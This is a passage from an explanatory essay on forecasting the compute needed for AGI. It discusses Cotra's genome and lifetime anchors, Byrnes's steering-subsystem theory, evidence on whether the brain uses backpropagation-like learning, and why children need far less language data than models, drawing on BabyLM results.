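Cotra's genome anchor also assumes that evolution produced the ability to learn, but by searching a much smaller space. Each base pair in DNA is one of four letters and so holds two bits, which makes the human genome about 750 megabytes. Cotra gives her hypothetical model one parameter for each byte, or 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, far fewer than the 3 × 10^14 in her neural-network anchors.

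The model still performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and each sample lasts about five years on average, roughly a generation. With one sample per parameter, the requirement is

10^16 × 1.6 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^33 FLOP.

Cotra's full distribution has a median of 3 × 10^33.

Cotra doubted that anyone could soon build a model like this. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in an ordinary network. Researchers would need to understand how a genome unfolds into a brain, or invent something equally compact. She found it more plausible to use the genome as a hint about how many long lessons an ordinary network needs, but even that reading fitted the evidence of 2020 poorly. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's, so by the same reasoning her video-game learner should have cost only about $2 million to train, not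 $200 million, and nobody had managed it.

Byrnes objected that the anchor would make sense only if people learned nothing after birth. He instead compared the genome to a learning algorithm's code and settings, such as the design of the network and the size of each training step. He compared an adult's synapses to the weights of a trained model, and one life to one training run.

The genome anchor instead matches the genome to the trained weights and a whole life to a single sample. Everything a person learns from birth to adulthood then has to fit into the model's temporary activity while it processes that sample. In ordinary networks, this activity usually holds less information than the weights, whereas an adult's synapses hold far more than the genome.

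Byrnes guessed that developers would need 10 to 100 full training runs to find good settings, though he said the number was not based on anything in particular. Multiplying the lifetime anchor by that number gives 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP before any inefficiency factor, which is more than seven orders of magnitude below the genome anchor. One reader of the exchange estimated from Cotra's charts that the median forecast would move to about 2035 if her other assumptions stayed the same.

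Byrnes's mapping is more convincing about where the information in an adult brain is stored than about the number of training runs. Developers of large language models can tune the settings on small models and then train the largest one once, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. That works when they already have an algorithm that responds well to tuning. The genome's small size doesn't show that its contents were easy to find, just as a six-digit code is short but can take a million guesses to discover.

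### How much is innate?

The genome is too small to list the connections in an adult brain. Storing 10^14 synapses, even at one byte each, would take more than 100,000 times the genome's capacity, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

Compact rules can build elaborate wiring, so people don't necessarily learn most of what they can do. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behavior comes from rules in the genome for wiring the brain, not from clever learning algorithms. In his view, animals start life with highly structured connections that also let them learn quickly. If he is right about people too, a newborn is more like a partly trained model than an untrained one, and the lifetime anchor leaves out the training that evolution did beforehand.

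Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, takes the other side. He holds that the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that it has no useful content until experience supplies some. By his own account, which he calls a caricature, many neural network modelers would agree. Opponents include evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think that natural selection built specialized mental modules. Others say the cortex went through "evolutionary pretraining", which Byrnes also rejects.

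In his theory, evolution's main contribution is a system outside the cortex that directs what the cortex learns, so babies are not blank slates.

### The steering system

Adam Marblestone, who works on both neuroscience and AI, explains this theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and produces reflexes and reward signals.

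Survival and reproduction would be useless as rewards, because an animal can't learn from its own death. The steering subsystem instead rewards things that usually help an animal survive and reproduce, such as food, warmth, play and exploration. Different rewards lead similar learners to different skills. For example, people pay attention to faces and voices and learn to deceive one another, while squirrels pay attention to acorns and learn to bury them.

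A simple innate signal can start a long chain of learning. In a 2012 computer model, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman gave a simulated infant a detector for events in which one object makes another move. The object causing the movement is often a hand, so the infant can learn what hands look like. If it can also detect faces, it can learn to work out where people are looking, because eyes tend to follow hands. Knowing where a parent is looking helps a child learn by imitation.

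Learned ideas must also be able to trigger innate rewards. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires feels shame, but her brainstem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that each learn to predict a particular response of the steering subsystem, such as crying or flinching. Over time, each circuit learns which thoughts come before the response, and those thoughts can then trigger it themselves.

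Marblestone cites several findings that fit the theory:

- In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.
- Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center.
- A young songbird's dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to its tutor's song or further from it. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate.

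The songbird result is the most direct evidence, because it shows a brain scoring its own performance against a memory and turning that scoring off in some situations. The count of cell types is weaker evidence, since regions that control breathing, temperature and hunger might need many kinds of cells whether or not they also train the cortex. Marblestone himself says the theory's details are far from validated. He expects testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

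If Byrnes and Marblestone are right, a compute figure leaves out the training signal. The lifetime anchor counts the operations a learner performs, and that count is the same whether its rewards are well designed or useless. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's system for learning games, which would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, however much computation it used. He argues that a cortex without a steering subsystem could still learn to predict sights and sounds but would have no goals.

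Marblestone thinks that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have barely explored which signals to train on. Searching for good signals also takes compute. If testing each set of rewards took one full childhood of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred tests would take 10^26 FLOP and a million would take 10^30, close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Researchers might avoid most of these tests by using small models or copying the signals from real brains. The search would then mainly require years of neuroscience, which no FLOP figure includes.

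### What people learn from one another

A student can learn calculus in a year because other people have already worked it out. The lifetime anchor includes the computation her brain needs to learn it but not the computation that went into discovering it. The evolution anchor also leaves out the discovery, because people worked out calculus long after natural selection had produced brains capable of it.

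Byrnes describes language, science and the modern economy as the work of billions of people over thousands of years. A billion brains running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10,000 years would perform about 3 × 10^35 FLOP, which is 11 orders of magnitude more than one childhood. This is only a rough illustration, since people spend most of their thinking on other things. A forecaster who wants a machine to match what human society can do, not just one educated person, may have to start from the larger number.

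Language models don't have to repeat that work, because their developers train them on its written record. A model can learn from a proof without going through the failed attempts that preceded it. The record also reflects some of what evolution contributed. People write about what they want, fear and admire, so a model that predicts their writing can imitate behavior produced by human reward signals, even if it has no such signals. Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from this kind of imitation, which he considers different from anything in biology. If he is right, pretraining corresponds to neither evolution nor childhood.

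Written text still leaves things out, since authors usually publish their results but not their dead ends, and a carpenter's sense of how hard to press a chisel may never be written down. Byrnes sees a larger gap. He claims that billions of today's language models, given thousands of years, could not create a civilization from nothing, and that a model can't invent language unless its training data already contains some. Nobody has tested this on anything like that scale, and a company that already has human text has no commercial reason to train a model without it. The claim matters because an AGI would have to add to human knowledge as well as use it. The disagreement is over whether a model that learns from the products of culture also acquires the abilities that produced them.

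### Whether evidence can settle the mapping

Byrnes's case for a low compute requirement depends on training corresponding to childhood and on the steering subsystem being simple enough for people to write, copy or find in a few attempts. The case for a very high requirement depends on the ability to learn being the part that takes the most compute to produce, with no low-compute substitute for the generations of natural selection. People who expect language models to become AGI must assume that the written record can replace most of what evolution and childhood provide.

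Evidence can test parts of each position. PaLM and AlphaStar already count against the simplest childhood and evolution mappings for existing methods. Neuroscientists can study how much useful structure the cortex has before experience shapes it, and AI researchers can measure how far in-context learning extends. Cotra noted in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples, but mostly ones that a person would already understand from the description and finish in under a minute. A model that mastered an unfamiliar profession over months with its weights fixed would be strong evidence for treating pretraining as evolution plus schooling.

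Knowing exactly which human abilities are innate would not be enough to determine how much computation it takes to train a model, because a model doesn't have to acquire each ability the way people did. Babies may be born expecting objects to have edges, and natural selection could have taken millions of years to produce that expectation. A programmer might build it into a network by hand or let the network learn it from photographs, and the two methods would require different amounts of computation.

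## Does the brain learn by anything like gradient descent?

In arguing against a large inefficiency factor, Byrnes assumes that the brain's learning algorithm differs fundamentally from the one that trains today's networks. Neuroscientists don't know which algorithm the brain uses, but recent experiments on mice provide direct evidence on part of the question, namely whether individual neurons receive their own error signals.

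### Credit assignment and backpropagation

Any learner with many adjustable parts has to work out which of them caused a mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. When a tennis player hits the ball into the net, the ball's flight doesn't show which of her hundred trillion or more synapses should change.

She could in principle alter one synapse slightly, play the stroke again and keep the change if the result improved. At one stroke a second, testing 10^14 synapses once each would take about three million years. Altering them all at once, at random, would be quicker, but the effects of the other changes would make each synapse's contribution hard to detect.

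Backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight in a single backward sweep, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forward. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. A network with three weights can represent this. Weight a connects the sight of the river to a hidden unit (one between input and output), weight b connects the hidden unit to the expected sound, and weight c connects it to the expected smell. All three weights start at 1 and the input is 1, so both predictions are 1. One day the bear has an ear injury and smells salmon but hears nothing, so the correct outputs are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

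1. The error, prediction minus outcome, is 1 for sound and 0 for smell.
2. The gradient for an output weight is its error times the hidden unit's activity, which gives 1 for b and 0 for c.
3. The hidden unit's share of the blame is each output error times the weight leading to that output, added up: (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 1. Multiplying by the input gives a gradient of 1 for a.
4. With a step size of 0.2, a and b both fall to 0.8 and c stays at 1.

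The next time the bear sees the river, the hidden unit's activity is 0.8. The prediction for sound is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is an improvement. The prediction for smell is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which is worse, although the bear had been right about the salmon. In a deeper network, the program repeats the third step for each layer, passing the error back toward the input.

### Why neurons can't follow the procedure exactly

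The third step uses b, the strength of a forward connection, to send an error backward. Neurons normally send spikes in only one direction, so the error would have to return through another synapse whose strength also equaled b. Neither synapse has direct access to the other's strength.

Timing is another difficulty. A training program runs the network forward, stores the activity of every unit and then runs the backward sweep. A brain keeps receiving sights and sounds while feedback arrives, and the two could interfere. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) lists several ways modelers have tried to keep feedback and sensory input apart. Some modelers limit the strength of the feedback or give it different timing. Others process it in separate neurons or in a separate part of the same neuron, or add a pathway that predicts the feedback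 and cancels it.

Errors can also be negative, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. A weight in an artificial network can switch between positive and negative, whereas a real neuron usually either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most detailed models of backpropagation in the cortex and lists both problems as unsolved.

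### Approximations and alternatives

The feedback route may not need exact copies of the forward weights. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights, a method they called feedback alignment, and their networks still learned. If the bear's feedback weight for sound were 0.5 instead of 1, the hidden unit's share of the error would be 0.5, and a would fall to 0.9 instead of 0.8, which is a smaller step in the right direction. A feedback weight of −0.5 would at first raise a instead of lowering it. In larger networks, training tends to correct such mismatches by gradually changing the forward weights. The feedback weights determine how the hidden units respond to an error, and the forward weights change until that response reduces the error.

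Feedback alignment works well on small problems, which shows that the brain doesn't need perfect copies. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Random feedback probably isn't enough by itself, then, to explain learning in a system as deep as the visual cortex.

Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), proposed that feedback changes neurons' activity and that each neuron learns from the resulting difference. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026) describes a version of this in which the difference arises over time. The error is the neuron's activity once the outcome arrives minus its activity while the network was making a prediction, so the neuron doesn't need a separate error channel. The paper presents its results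 as a first step in testing whether synapses follow such a rule.

Predictive coding models give errors a larger role. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and dedicated error neurons measure how far off the prediction is. Song and colleagues emphasize the order of events, which they call prospective configuration. The network first holds its input and output at what the animal experienced. The hidden neurons then settle into the activity that minimizes the total squared error, and the weights change only afterward.

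Let h be the activity of the hidden unit in the bear's network. The river predicts h = 1, while the silence fits best with h = 0 and the salmon with h = 1. The activity therefore settles where (h − 1)² + h² + (1 − h)² is smallest, at h = 2/3. At that level the network would predict the salmon too weakly, so c rises to partly make up for the lower activity, while a and b fall.

| | Predicted sound | Predicted smell |
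|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| What happened | 0 | 1 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The last row uses a step size of 0.5, which makes progress on sound about equal. For the same progress, prospective configuration does about a third as much damage to the memory of the salmon.

Song and colleagues compared the two methods on standard machine learning tasks, choosing the best step size for each. Prospective configuration learned faster when the weights changed after every example. It also forgot less when the network alternated between two sets of clothing images, and it did better on three classic reinforcement learning tasks. These problems are small by modern AI standards. Settling takes many rounds of computation per example, so a learner of this kind could need less data but more FLOP. Song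 and colleagues cite later work that reduces this computation by changing the weights after each round of settling.

They also tested the idea against human behavior. In an earlier experiment, people moved a stick toward a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. The experimenters later paired the "blue" push with a red background, and people still changed how they moved on blue trials. A small predictive coding network reproduced this effect, but a matching network trained by backpropagation did not. The predictive coding network did so because the push reactivated its hidden unit for the blue context.

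This result counts against simple backpropagation as an account of that behavior, but other explanations remain. Psychologists had already fitted the data with models in which people infer the context before they learn. A large network trained by backpropagation might also infer the context in its activity, as language models do when they learn in context.

The difference between predictive coding and backpropagation is partly a matter of degree. Song and colleagues note that a predictive coding network makes the same weight changes as backpropagation if it updates its weights after only the first few steps in which its activity settles. The changes differ if the activity settles fully first.

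### Looking for error signals in mice

The shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, might keep errors separate from ordinary signals. Sensory input tends to arrive near the cell body, while input from higher brain areas tends to arrive at the far end of the apical dendrite, a long branch that reaches toward the brain's surface.

In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for error signals in the dendrites of mice. They trained six mice to rotate a striped pattern on a screen using only the activity of eight to ten neurons. Half of these neurons turned the pattern toward a target angle when active, and the other half turned it away. The mice earned a reward for reaching the target. Because the researchers had chosen the neurons, they knew whether each one's activity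 should rise or fall, which nobody knows for a natural skill such as playing the piano. According to MIT, where the team works, the mice learned the task within a week.

The researchers measured how much stronger or weaker each neuron's signal far out on the dendrite was than its signal near the cell body would predict. When the pattern was getting closer to the target, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the neurons that helped and relatively weak in those that hindered. When the pattern moved away, the relation reversed. All six mice showed this. If the brain sent every neuron the same error signal, the relative strength of the dendritic signals should have risen and fallen together in both groups.

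In other mice, the researchers activated inhibitory cells that act on these dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared and the mice learned less well. The treatment also reduced the neurons' overall activity, so it could have interfered with learning in some other way. A general impairment is less likely because, in a separate mouse experiment, activating the same kind of inhibitory cell impaired the learning of new rules but not behavior the animals had already learned.

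The most important result is that the two groups responded in opposite ways. Francioni and colleagues could also tell from the dendrites whether a trial had earned a reward, with 63% accuracy against 50% for guessing, but this is much weaker evidence of a teaching signal. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) reports that the outcome of a trial could be read from nearly every region recorded in mice, so finding this information in a dendrite doesn't show that the neuron learns from it.

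It is also unclear whether the opposing signals change synapses or only affect the neuron's activity at the time. *Apical amplification* (2021) argued that the cortex uses feedback to apical dendrites mainly to boost signals that matter in the current context. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (2026) found that mice learning to lick toward a port often followed a miss with a second, better-aimed lick, and that activity in the outermost dendrites carried distinct information about these corrections. A signal that appears after an error might therefore reflect the correction already under way.

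Two features of the mouse experiment also limit what it can show about backpropagation. First, the dendritic signals followed the rate at which the error was changing, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. Second, the two groups of neurons controlled the screen directly, so they resembled output units, while backpropagation's distinctive step is calculating how hidden units contribute to the error. Francioni and colleagues found the same opposing pattern in other neurons whose activity resembled that of one group or the other, but neurons with similar activity may share inputs, with no error passing from one layer to the next.

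The experiment makes it much less likely that the cortex relies only on one signal sent to all its neurons, but it doesn't determine how the cortex computes the individual signals. Max and colleagues doubt that dendrites could compute them across many brain areas. In their simulations, dendrite-based models didn't scale beyond two areas, because small imperfections in the inhibition corrupted the errors. Their own model has separate error neurons in the cortex's upper layers and trains networks with many areas. But it stops learning if the error neurons' baselines vary even slightly, and real neurons vary a lot. Max and colleagues predict that adding noise to upper-layer neurons should disrupt learning much more than adding the same noise to deeper ones.

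### Dopamine as a prediction error

Neuroscientists have a closer match for a different machine learning algorithm. In temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning, the learner predicts how much reward is coming and corrects the prediction as events unfold:

error = reward now + reward now expected later − reward expected before

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1. At first it expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the unexpected tone brings no juice but raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 1, so the error at the tone is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The monkey now expects the juice, so its arrival produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

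In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded this pattern from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly, fired at the cue instead as the monkey learned, and paused when expected juice failed to arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern matched temporal-difference learning, which AI researchers had developed independently. Later experiments supported a causal role for dopamine neurons in learning. When Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of a fully expected reward, the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

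Some neuroscientists dispute the details. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice better fits an algorithm that works backward from a reward to its likely causes. Still, no other proposed match between a brain signal and a machine learning algorithm has as much evidence.

Dopamine solves only part of the credit assignment problem. It can signal that things went better than expected, but it reaches large groups of neurons at once. Mark Harnett, who led the mouse study at MIT, calls learning from such signals inefficient because all the neurons and synapses get essentially the same message. A game-playing network computes a similar overall error and uses backpropagation to divide it among the weights. The brain may combine a broadcast reward signal with more specific ones.

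### Similar representations

Trained networks and brains often respond to the same input in similar ways. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared networks that recognize objects with recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They fitted a formula that predicted each neuron's response from the activity of a network's units, and tested it on new images. Their best network accounted for about half of the predictable variation in neurons' responses in a region important for recognizing objects. Networks that recognized objects better tended to predict the neurons' responses better.

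Language models later did even better on this kind of test. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best ones accounted for nearly all of the predictable variation in some recordings of brain activity as people processed sentences. Even untrained networks with random weights scored fairly well.

Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalyzed three of the datasets in 2024 and found that simpler explanations accounted for much of the match. Brain activity changes slowly, so it looks similar at neighboring moments. The original method split some of these neighboring moments between the data used to fit the formula and the data used to test it. With this split, a feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. With a stricter test, sentence length and a word's position in the sentence explained the success of the untrained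 networks.

These criticisms don't show that every similarity is accidental. Slow drift in a recording can't easily explain why networks that recognize objects better also match monkey neurons more closely. But that link may come from the task rather than the learning rule, since any system that learns to recognize objects has to detect edges, combine them into shapes and ignore changes in lighting.

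Even a perfect match between the brain and a trained network would not show how efficiently either one learns, because it compares them after they have learned. For example, once their weights are fixed, the predictive coding networks of Song and colleagues make the same predictions as an ordinary network with the same weights. Yet the two can need different numbers of examples to learn something new.

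### One stream of experience or many

A brain has one body and lives through one sequence of events, while a training program usually runs many examples through copies of the same network, averages their gradients and updates the weights once. GPT-3's batches contained up to about three million tokens.

Averaging helps because a single example gives a noisy estimate of the best direction. If the errors are independent, averaging n estimates reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so averaging 100 examples cuts it to a tenth. Song and colleagues found that backpropagation depended heavily on this averaging, while prospective configuration needed it less.

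Some synapses may not need repeated examples. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (2023) describes a form of learning in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in which one prolonged electrical event in a neuron's dendrites strengthens inputs that were active within seconds of it. An animal needs to remember where it met a predator after a single encounter. Brains may still get some of the benefits of averaging by replaying experiences during rest and sleep.

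Larger batches let developers finish training sooner, but they may use more computation. In 2021 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained an image network in 3,000 steps, compared with 117,000 for the usual method. Each step used the whole training set, so the network processed about ten times as many images overall. With enough chips, the training could still take much less time.

It is less clear how far a brain-like algorithm could exploit this. Byrnes asked readers to imagine that engineers make ten copies of a model equivalent to an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a baking program, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Could the engineers then merge everything the copies learned into one model as good as one that had done all ten things in turn?

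Byrnes first assumed, as a worst case, that brain-like algorithms couldn't learn from several streams of experience at once, because people have only ever learned from one. A commenter replied that animals provide no evidence on this, because they can't split into copies and merge again, so natural selection would never have favored an algorithm that allowed it, even one that was just as good in other respects. The commenter also argued that any learner working from noisy estimates should benefit from having more of them.

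With gradient-based training, copies of a model that learn separately can be merged, at least under some conditions. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues trained eight copies of a language model on separate data and combined their changes only once every 500 steps. The resulting model performed as well as one trained by combining the changes at every step. However, the copies were small and were all learning to predict text, which is an easier test than merging copies that have learned unrelated skills.

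Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would help but didn't know how much. Some lessons depend on earlier ones, as advanced algebra depends on multiplication. Suppose a fifth of a 30-year education must happen in sequence and ten copies can share the rest perfectly. Each copy then needs 6 + 24/10 = 8.4 years of experience, and even unlimited copies can't reduce that below six years.

A computer can run a model faster than real time, so those years of experience could take much less calendar time. AlphaStar trained for 14 days. Byrnes reasoned that the same hardware could do the lifetime anchor's computation, which is about ten times larger, in about 140 days, or roughly 80 seconds of experience per second of real time. This assumes that a brain-like algorithm would run in parallel across chips as easily as AlphaStar did. At that speed, six years of experience would take less than a month.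 A serial learner would delay AGI by years only if its algorithm ran slowly on parallel chips, or if it had to learn mostly from people and physical objects, which can't be sped up.

### What a forecaster can infer

If the brain approximates backpropagation, that would support the premise that gradient-based training can produce general intelligence, but it wouldn't show that a machine needs only as much computation as a brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that two language model designs, the LSTM and the transformer that largely replaced it, improve at different rates as compute increases. Developers train both by backpropagation, so two systems can share a learning rule and still differ in efficiency. A brain that used backpropagation would owe its ability to learn from little data to something else, such as its wiring or innate rewards, and researchers who wanted a lower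 inefficiency factor would have to look there.

If the brain uses a very different rule, that would support Byrnes's objection. But it wouldn't rule out gradient-based training as a route to AGI, since a machine need not resemble the brain, and it wouldn't prove that the brain's rule is better for machines. Prospective configuration beats backpropagation on small problems, but Max and colleagues say backpropagation is the only method anyone currently uses in practice to train artificial networks for complex tasks.

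A better learning rule could change a forecast a lot. If it brought the inefficiency factor down to 1, companies could already afford the computation in the lifetime anchor, and the date would depend little on growth in computing power. A rule from neuroscience that trained a large language model on a tenth of the usual text would give forecasters much stronger evidence than another error signal found in mice.

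## Why does a person need so much less data than a language model?

Even a learning rule that needed only a tenth of the usual text would leave language models far less efficient than people. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from 2024, learned from about 9 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens to a word, that is about 7 trillion words, or 70,000 times the child's total. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a child who heard 30,000 words a day would need 821,250 years to hear as many words as the model had tokens.

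The number of words a person encounters is uncertain, but the uncertainty is small compared with the gap between people and language models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million words by age 13. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million by college age, and Llama would still have 20,000 times as many. Warstadt and colleagues put the usual gap at three or four orders of magnitude.

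### Is it a fair comparison?

Counting words leaves out everything else a child takes in. Suppose, for illustration, that a child's eyes deliver one megabyte of information a second for 14 hours a day. By age 13 she would have received about 2.4 × 10^14 bytes, more than six times the roughly 3.6 × 10^13 bytes in the model's 9 trillion tokens of text.

Counting raw bytes exaggerates a child's advantage, because one moment looks much like the next and most of what she sees has nothing to do with language. Children who are born blind also learn to speak fluently. Sight probably matters more for learning how objects fall or what people do in kitchens, which a language model has to infer from descriptions.

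A large model also learns more than any person. It can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages, and some of its trillions of words go toward that breadth. A fairer test would compare an ability that both learners have, such as grammar. Researchers often measure grammar with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that Pythia-410m, a small model that had seen about 300 billion tokens, got 80% of the pairs right, where guessing earns 50%. The model had seen 2,300 times as much language as a child and still got one pair in five wrong, so breadth of knowledge can't be the whole explanation for the difference in data.

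Children also choose what to attend to, and they can ask questions. A girl at the zoo who asks what the animal with the long horns is called hears the word "ibex" just when she can use it. She learns more from each word than a model in pretraining, which gets whatever text comes next, much of it repeating what the model has already learned. But choosing well is part of learning efficiently, and an AI system that could choose its own training data would also need less of it.

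### Computation per word

The lifetime anchor allows a rough comparison of how much work each learner does per word. This is arithmetic, not a measurement:

10^24 FLOP ÷ 10^8 words = 10^16 FLOP per word.

Training a language model takes about six FLOP per token for each active parameter (a weight the model uses on that token), with two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore uses about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 8 × 10^11 per word. The brain's figure per word is roughly 13,000 times higher.

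The total amounts of computation are much closer. By the same rule, training Llama 3.2 3B on 9 trillion tokens took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the lifetime anchor, not counting the larger models Meta used to help train it. A brain does a similar amount of computation on far fewer words, so it does much more per word. A machine might therefore need less data if it did more computation on each piece.

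The comparison makes this idea look stronger than it is, because it counts 32 years of the brain's computation (10^24 FLOP) but only 13 years of words (10^8). Over 13 years the brain performs about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per word. A word arrives every four seconds on average, counting nights, and in that time the brain also handles vision, movement, balance and running the body. If 1% of its computation serves language, that leaves 4 × 10^13 FLOP per word, about 50 times what the 100-billion-parameter model uses. Nobody knows the right percentage. With the same 1% and the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed, the brain's advantage disappears.

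### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from human amounts of text. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in the main track and up to 10 million in a smaller one. For the first edition, Warstadt and colleagues supplied a training set that was a little over half speech, including film subtitles and recordings of adults talking to children. Entrants could initially train on the data as many times as they liked. Since the third edition, the organizers have also limited the total number of words a model sees, counting repeats, which in practice allows about ten passes.

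The winners of the first edition used a network design adapted to small datasets and outscored Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words, on the competition's tests. The results are especially good in grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, of 81% for models limited to 10 million words and 86% for those limited to 100 million, both higher than Pythia-410m's score. On this one test, better design and repeated training on the same text made up for having about a thousand times less text.

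Bazin and colleagues are cautious about what such scores mean. The models still don't consistently match people on tests of syntax. People can also judge a sentence on its own, which is harder than picking the better of two. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words gets far more practice than a child who hears each sentence once.

Other abilities have proved harder. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but that entries fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on a test of everyday world knowledge stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Progress had also slowed. The best new entry in the main track averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while versions of GPT-BERT,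 the previous year's winner, reached 63.0.

*Baby Scale* (2026) found a similar split between grammar and knowledge in models trained on transcripts of video recordings from individual children's lives between the ages of 6 and 36 months. The models improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text did. This fits the idea that speech contains enough evidence to learn much of grammar, while children learn much of what they know about the world from other sources.

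*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth edition, which adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese and ends with a workshop in late October 2026. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that ranked first in that track when submitted and beat its baseline by 11 points. Edman and Fraser credit part of the gain to a large language model that summarized and translated the training text. The rules count the words in that text, but not the words used to train the larger model. The result is therefore good evidence that cleaner data helps, but much weaker evidence that a machine can learn from what a child hears.

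BabyLM has barely tested whether computation can replace data. The main-track GPT-BERT baseline has about 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens, including repeated passes over the same text. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is around 10^10 FLOP for each word in the training set, a millionth of the unadjusted figure for the brain. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between computation and score in the two text-only tracks, but all the entries used relatively little computation.

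### Fixed data, growing computation

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested the trade between data and computation in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text, about one and a half childhoods' worth of words, and studied how much better a model could get with no limit on computation.

Using a larger network and repeating the text helps for a while, but then the network begins to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues delayed this with weight decay, which makes memorizing harder by pulling every weight toward zero during training. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, which helps because each network tends to learn different regularities.

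They measured the gain by how much more text the ordinary approach would need to predict new text equally well. Averaging the predictions of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each worked as well as the ordinary approach would with 3.75 times the data. Extrapolating curves fitted to the results to unlimited computation raised the figure to 5.17. The advantage persisted in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Most of it also remained when the researchers trained one small network on text produced by eight others, so a developer needn't run all eight afterward.

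The largest gain came from training Llama 3.2 3B further on mathematical text. With 4 billion tokens, an average of eight models scored 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model that had used 73 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. Some of that reduction reflects a weak comparison, because the model with more data used its developers' original settings. Updating the weights after smaller batches was enough to raise the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Llama had also been trained on trillions of words before the experiment began.

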